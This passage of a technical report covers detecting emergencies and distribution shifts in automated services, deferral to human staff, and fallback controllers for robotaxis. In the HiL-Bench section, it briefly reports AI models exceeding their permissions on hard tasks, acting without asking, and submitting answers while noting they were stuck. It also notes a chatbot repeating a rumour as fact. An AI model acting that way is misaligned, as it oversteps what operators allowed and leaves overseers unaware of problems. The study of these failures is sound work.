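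The network was usually even more confident about real digits, giving a real digit a higher confidence score than a noise image about 90% of the time. This percentage is called the AUROC, and it is 50% for a detector that guesses at random and 100% for a perfect one. Confidence scores had an AUROC of 95% at separating photographs of scenes from the objects a network had learned, but only 61% at separating words in blogs from words in the newspaper text a model was trained on.

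Other detectors measure how far an input lies from the training data, using the features that the network extracts from it. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that neither approach measures whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. A low confidence score means that the model does not strongly favor any one of its known categories. A large distance means that the features are unusual, but the network learned only the features it needed for its own task, and these may not distinguish new kinds of input. In one test, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. The distance score had an AUROC of 54%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

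They also tested confidence scores on 14 larger models, setting the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed. On average, more than 60% of the unfamiliar images passed too.

Training on examples of strange inputs has limited benefits. Li and colleagues added an "anything else" category to a classifier and found that it worked only when the strange examples in training resembled those in the test. A company that trained its detector on floods might therefore get little help in recognizing an attack. Another method, which trains a network to be unsure about outliers, reduced the network's accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered images.

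A disaster can look ordinary. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes a test that resembles this case, in which familiar objects appeared in unusual styles and unfamiliar objects appeared in ordinary photographs. Existing detectors had AUROCs of about 50% to 69%, and the paper's new method reached 80%.

### Tests for a batch of data

One strange input says little about whether a whole city has changed. A two-sample test compares a batch of recent data with a batch from ordinary conditions. It calculates how likely such a large difference would be if nothing had changed. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses this measure:

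Z = the largest value, over all z, of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

F(z) is the share of readings at or below z. If 30% of trips usually take ten minutes or less and 55% do today, the gap at ten minutes is 0.25. The test finds the largest gap anywhere in the range.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, made artificial changes to two image collections, such as adding noise, rotating pictures or removing part of a category. The best method tested a classifier's output probabilities instead of the raw pixels. It detected 19% of the changes from 10 images, 47% from 50, 65% from 500 and 79% from 10,000. It detected 54% of large changes from 20 images but needed 10,000 to detect the same share of small ones.

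When a change affected only 10% of the images, the method detected it 28% of the time with 200 images. This is a problem for a citywide monitor, because a fire may change the data from only a few streets. Testing each neighborhood separately would make the fire easier to detect, but the additional tests would create more chances of a false alarm.

Many of the differences that such tests find are harmless. In one experiment, Rabanser and colleagues gave a classifier images of the same objects from angles it had not trained on. The test detected the change, but the classifier was just as accurate. To separate harmful changes from harmless ones, they propose asking people to label the most unusual examples and checking the model's answers against those labels. That can work for a slow change, but there may be no time for it in an attack.

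### Change-point alarms

A company that watches a continuous stream can use a change-point alarm, which looks for the moment when the stream begins to behave differently. One of the oldest is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician Ewan Page published in 1954. For an increase, the formula is:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − μ − k)

Here x_t is the latest reading, μ is the normal average and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm goes off when S_t exceeds a threshold h. For example, an area might normally have 20 ride requests per minute, with an allowance of 5 and a threshold of 40.

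| Minute | Requests | Requests minus 25 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 35 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 45 | 20 | 30 |
| 4 | 50 | 25 | 55 (alarm) |

CUSUM can also catch a small increase that lasts. If requests stay at 28 per minute, the total grows by 3 each minute and passes 40 in the fourteenth minute. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but delays every real one.

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) measured this trade-off in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*. In one experiment, detectors monitored a model's errors on an artificial data stream in which the correct answers gradually changed. The table converts the results to time by assuming one observation per second. ADWIN is a detector that compares older and newer data and adjusts how far back it looks.

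| Detector | Model it monitored | Average delay | Changes missed | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | Adaptive decision tree | 14 minutes | 30% | 8 hours |
| CUSUM | Naive Bayes, a simpler model | 48 minutes | 60% | 25 hours |
| ADWIN | Adaptive decision tree | 7 minutes | 30% | 1.2 hours |

ADWIN was twice as fast as CUSUM with the same model, but it gave a false alarm more than once every 75 minutes. The choice of model also made a large difference, so a company cannot assume that a detector's published speed will hold for its own system. Iovine and colleagues then compared ten detectors on 16 datasets, and none was best on every measure.

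### Results when the right answer changes

In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets. They shuffled each dataset to remove any changes it already contained, then introduced a new one at a random point. They repeated this 50 times for each dataset and type of change.

One type of change was a concept shift, in which the correct label changes but the inputs don't, as when the police close an empty road. The researchers created this shift by replacing one correct label with another. They gave each detector an F1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that were right with the share of changes it caught and has a maximum of 1. A detector that monitored only the inputs scored 0.98 when the researchers scrambled the order of the input columns and 0 when they changed the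 labels.

Detectors that monitored the model's errors could detect the new labels, but the best scored only 0.37 when the change was sudden. CUSUM scored 0.10. Another detector, GMA, caught nearly every change of every type, but only about 5% to 8% of its alarms were correct.

This would be harder in real services, because the benchmark revealed the correct answer immediately after each prediction. A navigation app may have no record that a road was impassable until a driver reports it, and a driver who turns around may never report it.

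Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran detectors for 30 simulated days on data that did not change and counted the false alarms. The population stability index, a common industry measure, gave a false alarm on all 30 days when each day's batch had 50 records, and on an average of 1.6 days when it had 200. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test averaged less than one false alarm in 30 days at every batch size. When the data did change, it detected the largest change on up to 90% of days.

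Singh also reports that a stricter threshold, meant to correct for testing many variables at once, greatly reduced false alarms. His detailed results do not support this, because the figures with and without the correction are identical. Without a correction, 14 independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false alarm on about half of all days. Both sets of figures are lower than that, which suggests that the software had applied a correction in both cases.

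Eliminating false alarms can make a detector useless. *What Changed?* (2026) adjusted several detectors until they gave no false alarms on unchanging data. Page–Hinkley, a close relative of CUSUM, then missed every change in one standard test, and ADWIN missed 60%. Two others gave false alarms at every setting. The detectors that monitored errors still went off when only the inputs had changed, which would wrongly suggest that the model needed retraining.

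*Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) reports that, on one type of artificial data stream, models made more errors after a correct alarm than models that ran without a detector. One possible reason is that a model that restarts after an alarm loses useful experience along with the outdated part.

### Looking for harm instead of change

Several newer methods are designed to ignore harmless changes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) counts a change as harmful only if it raises the model's average loss, a measure of its errors, too far above the normal level. *WATCH* (2025) adapts to mild changes and helps diagnose serious ones. It runs one monitor on the inputs and another on how well the model's predictions match the outcomes. If both raise an alarm, the inputs have probably moved too far from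 the training data. If only the second does, the same inputs probably now lead to different outcomes.

When outcomes arrive late or never, a monitor can look for disagreement between models. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, describe a method called D3M, which works in three steps:

1. During training, the software learns a range of slightly different models that all fit the data.
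2. On ordinary data, it records how often these alternatives contradict the main model.
3. In use, it raises an alarm if the contradictions become more frequent than in 90% of the ordinary batches.

With batches of 50, D3M detected 69% of harmful changes in heart disease records, 74% in a set of everyday images and 99% in tissue images from different hospitals. With batches of 10, the figures were 38%, 40% and 89%. The heart disease results varied widely between runs. On another hospital's records, D3M gave few alarms over several years in which the model remained accurate, but gave alarms when the patients were much older than those in the training data.

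The threshold in these tests is set to allow false alarms on about 10% of ordinary batches, so a company that checked once an hour would get two or three false alarms a day.

These methods come closer to testing whether the objective still applies, but they measure harm by the model's prediction errors. They would miss a surge-pricing formula that predicts demand perfectly during an attack, or a delivery that arrives on time during a tornado warning. Detecting these failures requires information about what is happening in the world.

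### A concert and an attack can look the same

The ride requests in the CUSUM example could come from a crowd leaving a stadium or a crowd running from a gunman. A more sensitive detector would flag either crowd sooner but would not distinguish them any better. A calendar of events would help, since a jump in demand outside an arena at 11 p.m. is less suspicious if a concert was due to end then. But a scheduled concert would not rule out an attack, because attackers sometimes target concerts.

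Emergency calls are more informative, because a concert may produce a few calls about injuries, while an attack produces many calls about the same place within minutes. Power companies' outage maps, smoke sensors and satellite detections of heat can reveal other kinds of disaster. The service itself can also provide useful signals. Waymo, for example, has a new alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights.

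Much of the best early information is text, which a simple counter cannot interpret. A language model could read police posts, call summaries and local news, then record what reportedly happened, where, and who said so. A fixed rule could then determine when to act on that record, for example by requiring either an official source or two independent reports. This might have shortened Uber's delay in suspending surge pricing after the London Bridge attack.

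Early reports are often wrong, as with Facebook's false alert in Bangkok, and several outlets may repeat the same mistake. A language model may repeat a rumor as fact, as Grok did after the Bondi Beach attack. The rule should therefore count original sources instead of articles, and staff should be able to read the text that triggered each alarm.

The benchmarks described above do not test this combination of sources. A company could test it by replaying old messages from both ordinary nights and emergencies, in the order they arrived, and recording detection delays and false alarms. The emergencies would have to be more recent than the language model's training data, because otherwise the model might have learned how they ended.

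### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose one hour in 1,000 is an emergency. A detector catches 99% of emergencies and gives a false alarm in 1% of ordinary hours. Over 100,000 hours, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Ordinary hour | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, about 9%, are real. The detector is accurate, but ordinary hours are so much more common that even a small error rate produces many false alarms. In one year, a city would have about nine real alarms and 87 false ones. If the company monitored 100 neighborhoods separately with the same detector, it would get about 24 false alarms a day.

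One hour in 1,000 is also a high estimate for something as rare as a terrorist attack. At one hour in 100,000, only about 0.1% of the alarms would be real.

Improving the detection rate from 99% to 100% would barely help, but reducing the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise the share of alarms that are real from 9% to about 50%. Checking alarms against a second source can also raise this share. Suppose the company acts only if emergency calls confirm the alarm, and this check confirms 90% of real emergencies and 1% of false alarms. It would confirm about 89 of the 99 real alarms and about 10 of the 999 false ones, so 90% of the confirmed alarms would be real. However, the company would then miss 11 emergencies in 100 instead of one.

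This calculation assumes that the two sources' errors are unrelated. If a fireworks display causes both a rush for rides and a burst of emergency calls, the second source adds much less information.

False alarms also limit what a company should do when an alarm first goes off. If 9% of alarms are real, there are about ten false ones for each real one, so a response is worthwhile only if it does more than ten times as much good in a real emergency as it does harm in a false alarm. Freezing surge prices for ten minutes while someone investigates could easily meet this standard. Shutting down a robotaxi fleet probably would not, because false alarms would leave passengers without a ride many times a year.

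The first response should therefore cause little disruption and be easy to reverse, and a company can take stronger measures as evidence accumulates. A navigation app might first stop sending extra traffic into the area, then route everyone around it once a second source confirms a fire. Staff also need protection from constant interruptions, because if nine alarms in ten are false, people may start to dismiss them all without looking, including the real one.

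### Late orders in Altadena and Lahaina

An official declaration avoids much of this uncertainty. When officials order an evacuation, they state directly that normal priorities no longer apply, and they usually name the area. Waze's evacuation feature, California's limit on price increases and the French heat rule for couriers all rely on some kind of official notice, so their protection begins only when the authorities act.

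The Eaton fire started in the hills above Altadena, in Los Angeles County, shortly after 6 p.m. on January 7, 2025. Officials ordered people in the eastern part of the town to leave that evening. They did not order people west of Lake Avenue to leave until about 3:25 a.m., some nine hours after the fire began, when houses there were already burning. Nearly everyone the fire killed died in west Altadena.

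The county hired McChrystal Group, a consulting firm, to review its response. The firm's after-action report describes outdated policies, unclear responsibilities and communication problems rather than a single cause. It also records that fire staff suggested evacuating the foothill communities, including Altadena, around midnight. The evacuation order for Altadena's west side came more than three hours later, so at least part of the delay came after someone had recognized the danger.

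In Lahaina, on the Hawaiian island of Maui, a fire that crews had thought was out flared up again on the afternoon of August 8, 2023. It spread through the town in strong winds and killed 102 people. The county sent an evacuation alert to phones more than an hour after the fire flared up, but many residents had already lost mobile service. Officials never sounded the outdoor sirens. The head of the county's emergency agency later said he had feared that people would mistake them for a tsunami warning and go uphill, toward the fire.

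Official warnings can also be false alarms. Two days after the Eaton fire began, Los Angeles County mistakenly sent nearly 10 million people an evacuation warning meant for a much smaller area near a new fire. A navigation app that obeyed every official message could have treated the whole county as an area to avoid. The software should check whether a warning covers a plausible area and, if it does not, ask the authority to confirm it.

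The delays of seven to 48 minutes in the CUSUM and ADWIN table can't fairly be compared with the nine-hour delay, because those detectors ran on an artificial stream and the times assume one observation per second. A traffic detector might have detected little in west Altadena at 2 a.m., when empty streets are normal and many residents are asleep. Reports from fire crews, emergency calls and satellite images would have been more useful, although a detector would still have had to identify which streets were in danger.

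Officials and automatic detectors tend to make different mistakes, so a company has good reason to use both. A credible evacuation order should trigger strong measures immediately, even if the company's own data look normal, but the lack of an order should never cancel an alarm from other sources. A service that relied on orders alone would have treated west Altadena as an ordinary neighborhood until 3:25 a.m.

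## Experiments on deferring to people and asking for help

When a system may be working in abnormal conditions, it can pass a decision to a person. Its errors go uncorrected if it does this too rarely, but too many requests take staff away from more urgent cases.

### Chow's rule

Engineers call the basic rule for this choice Chow's rule, after the computer scientist C. K. Chow. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and a deferral costs d. A system with confidence p in its best answer has an expected cost of 1 − p if it acts on that answer, so it should defer when 1 − p is greater than d:

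defer if p < 1 − d

If asking costs a tenth as much as an error, the system should ask whenever its confidence is below 90%.

This version assumes that the person is always right. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) gives a more general penalty for deferring, made up of a fixed amount for consulting an expert and a further amount if the expert is wrong. If the fixed amount is 0.1, the further amount is 1 and the expert errs in 15% of such cases, the average penalty for deferring is 0.25 and the threshold falls to 75%.

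### Learned deferral and misleading confidence

Chow's rule uses only the system's confidence. In learned deferral, the software also learns when the person is likely to do better. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, use samples of the expert's decisions to train both a classifier, which produces an answer, and a rejector, which decides whether to use that answer or pass the case to the expert. One way to build such a system is to add deferral as an extra category, so software with ten possible answers gets an eleventh, "ask the expert". If the software classifies 70% of blurry pictures correctly and the staff only 65%, it can learn to keep those cases despite its low confidence.

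A disaster can make these lessons outdated. The software's confidence may stay high while its accuracy falls, and staff who are usually reliable may do worse when smoke covers the camera.

Confidence scores can be misleading even without a disaster. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, had language models answer each question 20 times and used the share of matching answers as a confidence score. On medical questions, the smaller of two models was right only 68% of the time when all 20 answers agreed. Under Chow's rule with a deferral penalty of 0.25, a model should defer to the expert when its chance of being right is below 75%. This model should therefore have deferred even when its answers were unanimous, but a system that took the 100% confidence score literally would have kept those answers.

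Comparing the model's answers with the expert's can correct this, but the system gets the expert's answer only when it defers. If it starts out too confident about one kind of question, it may stop deferring on those questions and never get the answers that would correct it. The algorithm that Saketos and colleagues propose therefore assumes low accuracy until it has evidence of higher accuracy. They measured regret, which is how much worse a method does than a policy that knows the model's true accuracy. On the medical questions, taking the score literally produced 20 to 65 times as much regret as their best algorithm. On mathematics questions, where agreement was a better guide to accuracy, the literal approach was competitive with the basic version of their algorithm.

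### A guarantee that depends on a mentor

Learning from errors is little use if the first error kills someone. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor for help, and the mentor shows it what they would do. The agent's payoff at each step is its chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and its overall score is the product of these payoffs. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps.

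Their method works roughly as follows:

1. The agent keeps a set of candidate policies and uses one of them to propose an action.
2. It measures how close the situation is to earlier ones in which the mentor took that action. If none is close enough, it asks the mentor and does what the mentor would do.
3. It also asks at random from time to time, and gives more weight to the candidates that agree with the mentor.

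A robot using inverse reward design would tend to avoid an unfamiliar feature, whereas this agent can learn how to handle it.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if a mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks the mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into so many small regions that the agent never asks about most of them. Advice about one region doesn't help the agent in the others, so it has to guess in every region it hasn't asked about.

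The guarantee also requires that the agent know a set of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn, and that the mentor's advice carry over to similar situations, which Plaut, Zhu and Russell call local generalization. Then, as the number of decisions grows, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor approaches zero, and so does the share of decisions on which it asks for help. If the mentor is unsafe, the agent may be unsafe too.

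Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this result to agents that must also do their job well. They acknowledge that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it may ask very often. For T decisions in situations that n numbers describe, the number of requests grows in proportion to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

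If we ignore the formula's other factors, a million decisions would require about 32,000 requests if n is 1 and about 530,000 if n is 10. Describing a robotaxi's surroundings would take far more than ten numbers.

Local generalization can also fail in a disaster. The road that police closed in Bel Air may have produced the same traffic data as an open one. An agent with only those data could not distinguish the two situations, so it would drive on without asking because the mentor had approved the open road.

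### Agents that ask too late

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested methods of asking for help in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to run right. In the test levels the coin could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it. The researchers let the agent ask for help from a second agent trained on the test levels, and ran each method on 1,000 levels.

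Every method of asking for help was better than never asking. But agents that asked when their confidence was low mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after they had passed the coin. Asking at random times worked better than using any of the five confidence measures and about as well as using a detector of unusual images. Random requests came throughout the level, so the expert sometimes took over before the agent made its mistake.

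The agent's network may not have represented the coin, because running to the right had always been enough. When the researchers trained a separate policy on the test levels and gave it the raw images, it asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never otherwise. A similar policy that saw only the agent's internal features asked less often when the coin was visible than when it was not. A routing model that learned only from travel times might likewise have no internal sign of smoke. If so, a confidence score computed from that model could not reveal the smoke.

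*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) is a larger comparison, of 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm. At each step the agent either acted or gave control to an expert it had never worked with in training, and each step under the expert's control reduced the score. No method was best in more than three environments, and in several, asking for help at random again beat more elaborate methods. Simple confidence scores clearly beat an anomaly detector in 10 environments, although the detector had done better in CoinRun.

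A company therefore has no standard method it can adopt without testing. Danesh and colleagues suggest testing in advance by training a deliberately weakened agent and letting it ask the normal agent for help on familiar tasks. This stands in for the normal agent asking an expert for help on unfamiliar tasks. Methods they tuned this way came first in 14 of the 19 environments.

If a company sent a random 1% of its software's confident decisions to staff for review, it would catch some errors that a confidence threshold misses. During an emergency it could reduce that share, but stopping the checks completely would hide any new errors.

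### Language models that seldom ask

Language models can describe what they don't know, but they often don't ask about it. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or muddled three to five pieces of information in each. One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a race without defining "quick". A model usually discovers such a gap only after starting work, and can then ask a simulated human a question. The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

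| Model | Databases, full information | Databases, had to ask | Software, full information | Software, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

A model had to resolve every gap to pass, so these scores understate how often the models asked good questions. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. The GPT models usually failed by acting on a wrong belief without noticing a gap. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway, and better gap detection would not fix that.

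The researchers trained a smaller model with a reward of 0.3 for each useful question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a bonus for the share of gaps it found. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more of the 30 test tasks in each field. Training on databases also improved its questions about software, and vice versa.

Newer models have improved on a related problem, exceeding their permissions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, when tasks were difficult or impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 48% of cases without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But a model that stays within its permissions can still fail to report a problem, and staff cannot take over a problem they don't know about.

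### When the helper is busy

Most of these experiments assume a helper who is always available. The simulated human in HiL-Bench answers every relevant question, and Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty for asking never changes. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues note that a mentor may not be available. In a disaster, many systems may need the same few people at once.

Suppose a robotaxi company has 40 remote assistants who take 30 seconds per request. Together they clear 80 requests a minute, which is enough on an ordinary day. Then a disaster raises requests to 120 a minute:

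requests waiting after t minutes = (120 − 80) × t

After ten minutes, 400 requests are waiting. The staff handle 80 a minute, so a new request has to wait five minutes. After 20 minutes, 800 are waiting and the delay is ten minutes. Even if new requests fall to 60 a minute after the first ten minutes, the staff need another 20 minutes to clear the backlog.

The penalty for asking, d, has therefore risen, so the threshold should fall. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error, 0.02 for asking when the answer is immediate, and 0.01 for each minute of waiting.

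| What d includes | d | Ask if confidence is below |
|---|---|---|
| An immediate answer | 0.02 | 98% |
| Plus the car's own five-minute wait | 0.07 | 93% |
| Plus the delay to other cars | 0.22 | 78% |

The last row includes the delay that a request causes for other cars. Each request takes up 0.75 seconds of the team's capacity, so it delays every later request in the backlog by that much. If 1,200 more requests arrive before the backlog clears, the total delay is 15 minutes, which adds 0.15 to d. A car with 90% confidence should ask on an ordinary day. During the surge, it would still ask if it considered only its own wait, but if it also considers the delay to other cars, it should decide for itself.

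Saketos and colleagues prove a similar result for an expert with a queue. The best threshold falls as the queue grows, and it matches Chow's rule when answers are immediate. With the costs in their main experiments, the threshold would be 75% for immediate answers, but it never exceeds about 69% at the slower service rate they tested. They assume that demand is steady, that the expert is always right, and that the system must use its own answer when the queue is full.

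Language models can learn to weigh the cost of errors against the cost of human labor when deciding whether to involve a person. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) tested them on five kinds of decision, including loan approvals and content moderation, varying both costs. After training on written examples of the reasoning, a model made nearly optimal choices, including in fields it had not trained on. A company could update the labor cost as its queue of cases awaiting human review grows, though the study did not test this.

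A lower threshold makes sense only when an error is tolerable. If a wrong decision could kill someone, the penalty for it might be 10,000 instead of 1, and the same d of 0.22 would put the threshold at 99.998%. A car that estimates a 90% chance that an intersection is clear should not cross just because the staff are busy. It needs a safer option, such as leaving the traffic lane.

### Triage, pooled answers and time limits

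A company can reduce the harm from a backlog without hiring anyone by answering the most urgent requests first. In the example, a car blocking an ambulance would wait five minutes in an ordinary queue, but if its request went to the front, the next free assistant could take it within a second or so. Smith warns that managing requests poorly could cause delays that keep growing, worse than those from a staff shortage alone. One reason may be that a stranded car traps others behind it, which then send their own requests.

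Pooled answers reduce the number of requests that staff must handle. Suppose 90 of the 120 requests each minute concern the same blackout. If one person confirms the blackout for the whole region, only 30 requests a minute still need individual answers. The staff could then clear the backlog of 400 in eight minutes, even if every waiting car still needed a separate reply. But one wrong answer would now reach every car, so a pooled answer should cover a defined area and expire after a short time unless someone renews it, and staff should keep checking a random sample of cars.

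Each request also needs a time limit that fits the situation. A car in a parking space can wait ten minutes, but one outside a fire station may have only seconds before it has to act on its own. Assistants should see a current picture when they answer, because a crossing that was clear when the car asked may have people in it five minutes later.

Some requests could go to a more capable AI model instead of a person. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes a smaller model that keeps estimating its chance of success as it works and hands the task to a more capable model when the expected benefit is large enough. This could reduce the staff's workload, but it works only if the estimates are accurate, and the more capable model may make the same mistake.

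### The people who take over

People can be slow to take over from a machine. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found that drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. A system that gave every driver five seconds would not give some of them enough time.

People can also take over badly, especially if they have had little practice. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots stalled the plane, which hit the Atlantic less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the pilots had no training in flying the plane by hand at high altitude. One accident cannot show how often this happens, but it illustrates a general problem. As automation improves, people get less practice and the cases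 left to them get harder.

Remote assistants answer requests all day, so they are well practiced at ordinary problems, but few of them have probably handled an earthquake. They also make mistakes in normal conditions. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo had told Markey that its cars can reject suggestions from staff, but this car did not reject the incorrect information.

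### Standards for remote assistance

Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, questioned seven American driverless-vehicle companies in February 2026, and all seven refused to disclose how often their staff help the vehicles. Only Waymo had assistants overseas, who must have a local driver's license but not an American one. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, so their mistakes could affect the car's movements more directly than bad advice would.

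His office also compared latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the assistant. The averages ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and Waymo's was 150 for assistants in the United States and 250 for those overseas. The report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but the office found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote advice. Several companies said their cars would typically pull over if the connection became too slow.

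Latency matters a great deal when someone steers a car remotely. When assistants only give cars advice during a blackout, a shortage of staff is a much bigger problem than latency, since a five-minute wait is 1,200 times as long as a 250-millisecond delay. Moving Waymo's overseas assistants to the United States would not shorten the queue unless the company also hired more of them.

Waymo's 70 or so remote assistants include a specially trained emergency team in the United States, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If each request took 30 seconds, 70 people could handle 140 a minute. They would fall behind if more than about one in 21 of the fleet's roughly 3,000 cars asked for help every minute. Outsiders cannot tell how close the company comes to that limit on a normal day without knowing its request rates and answer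 times.

Markey (2026) asked NHTSA in March to investigate the companies' remote operations, while accepting that remote assistance is not inherently unsafe and may be an important backup. A federal standard could start with the figures the companies withheld. It could also set a maximum waiting time during a surge, because a yearly average would hide a few hours of very long waits. California's new law lets each company estimate its own busiest moment, but a federal regulator could specify the surge, for example by requiring a company to handle requests from half its cars in a city within ten minutes.

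## Evidence on fallback modes from vehicles and financial markets

If nobody answers a robotaxi's request for help, the car still has to do something. A company can settle this in advance by preparing a fallback mode, and engineers and financial regulators have designed such modes for decades. A fallback mode has four parts:

- a trigger, which is the event or measurement that starts it
- a reduced function, which is what the system still does while the mode lasts
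- authority, meaning who or what may start the mode and end it
- conditions for returning to normal.

Under the European Commission's rules for cars that park themselves, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), a car must go directly to a safe stop if its system recognizes misuse or damage. If a brief positioning error makes the car appear to have left its permitted area, it may continue once it has confirmed its location. After a safe stop, a driver can take over manually.

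*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) proposes dividing authority over critical infrastructure between software and people according to the type of decision. Software can act alone when people are too slow, as when it balances an electricity grid within milliseconds. In a crisis, people should set the goals, safety limits and thresholds for escalation, although stress and too much information can impair their judgment. A company could combine these ideas by letting software start a fallback mode and requiring a person to end it. But if the alarm was false and the staff were busy, service would stay reduced for longer than necessary, so it might be better for mild measures to expire automatically.

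### A simple controller that can take over

Runtime assurance means monitoring a complex system while it operates and restricting it when it approaches a limit. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first used to test new controllers on safety-critical machines, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It has three components:

1. A high-performance controller normally runs the machine. It may be a neural network that nobody can prove safe.
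2. A monitor checks whether the machine is approaching an unsafe state.
3. If it is, a simpler controller that engineers trust takes over.

Two copies of the same neural network would not give this protection, because both could misread a scene in the same way. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes this point about ordinary redundancy and explains that backups should use different methods or sensors so that they share fewer faults.

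The monitor has to act while the simple controller can still prevent the accident. Suppose a car is traveling at 15 meters per second, its brakes reduce its speed by 5 meters per second every second, and the switch takes half a second:

distance needed = 15 × 0.5 + 15² ÷ (2 × 5) = 30 meters

The switch must therefore happen at least 30 meters before an obstacle. If water or ash on the road makes the brakes half as effective, the car needs 52.5 meters. A monitor still set for a dry road will switch too late, so a disaster can cause the trusted part of the system to fail too.

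Engineers disagree about how much they need to prove in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one approach that relies on thorough verification of the backup, monitor and switch, and another that makes no assumptions about the backup because the system can always return to the last safe path it computed. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) takes the second approach. Before following a new command, the software checks whether a safe plan will still be available afterward. If so, it follows the command and saves the plan. Otherwise, it follows the last plan it saved.

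Neural networks controlled a simulated group of F-16 fighter jets. The networks sometimes gave unsafe commands, but a safety architecture provably prevented collisions. The proof depends on the model of the aircraft, so it doesn't show how the software would handle a damaged wing.

Since 2014, the US Air Force has flown F-16s with a system that compares the plane's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If the plane is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. There is no comparison group, but some of the pilots had lost consciousness in a dive and would almost certainly have died. The designers' first priority was to do no harm, their second was to avoid getting in the pilot's way, and their third was to prevent collisions. The system therefore waits until the last moment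 to act, which keeps false alarms rare enough for pilots to leave it on.

This works well because the system can estimate the distance to the ground. A navigation app cannot measure the danger on a road as directly, so engineers would have to give its monitor a substitute, such as an official closure or heat detected by satellite.

### Where a driverless car should stop

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard better known as J3016, says a car's fallback should end in a minimal risk condition, a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At level 3 of the standard's automation scale, a person must be ready to take over and reach this condition if necessary. At level 4, which robotaxi companies aim for, the automated system must be able to reach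 it without a person's help.

The standard allows a level 4 car to leave the traffic lanes or return to a depot, but it also allows the car to stop "within its current travel path". Its definition covers only the risk of a crash, so it leaves out the kind of ambulance delays that occurred during the San Francisco blackout.

Bryant Walker Smith, the legal scholar who commented on the blackout, argues that this definition needs a minimum standard. In an essay for Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2022), he distinguishes the attainable condition, which is the best the automated system can do, from the expected condition. The expected condition is what the system should do given the state of the road and the rest of the vehicle, with no allowance for its own limitations.

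| What happens | Attainable | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane |
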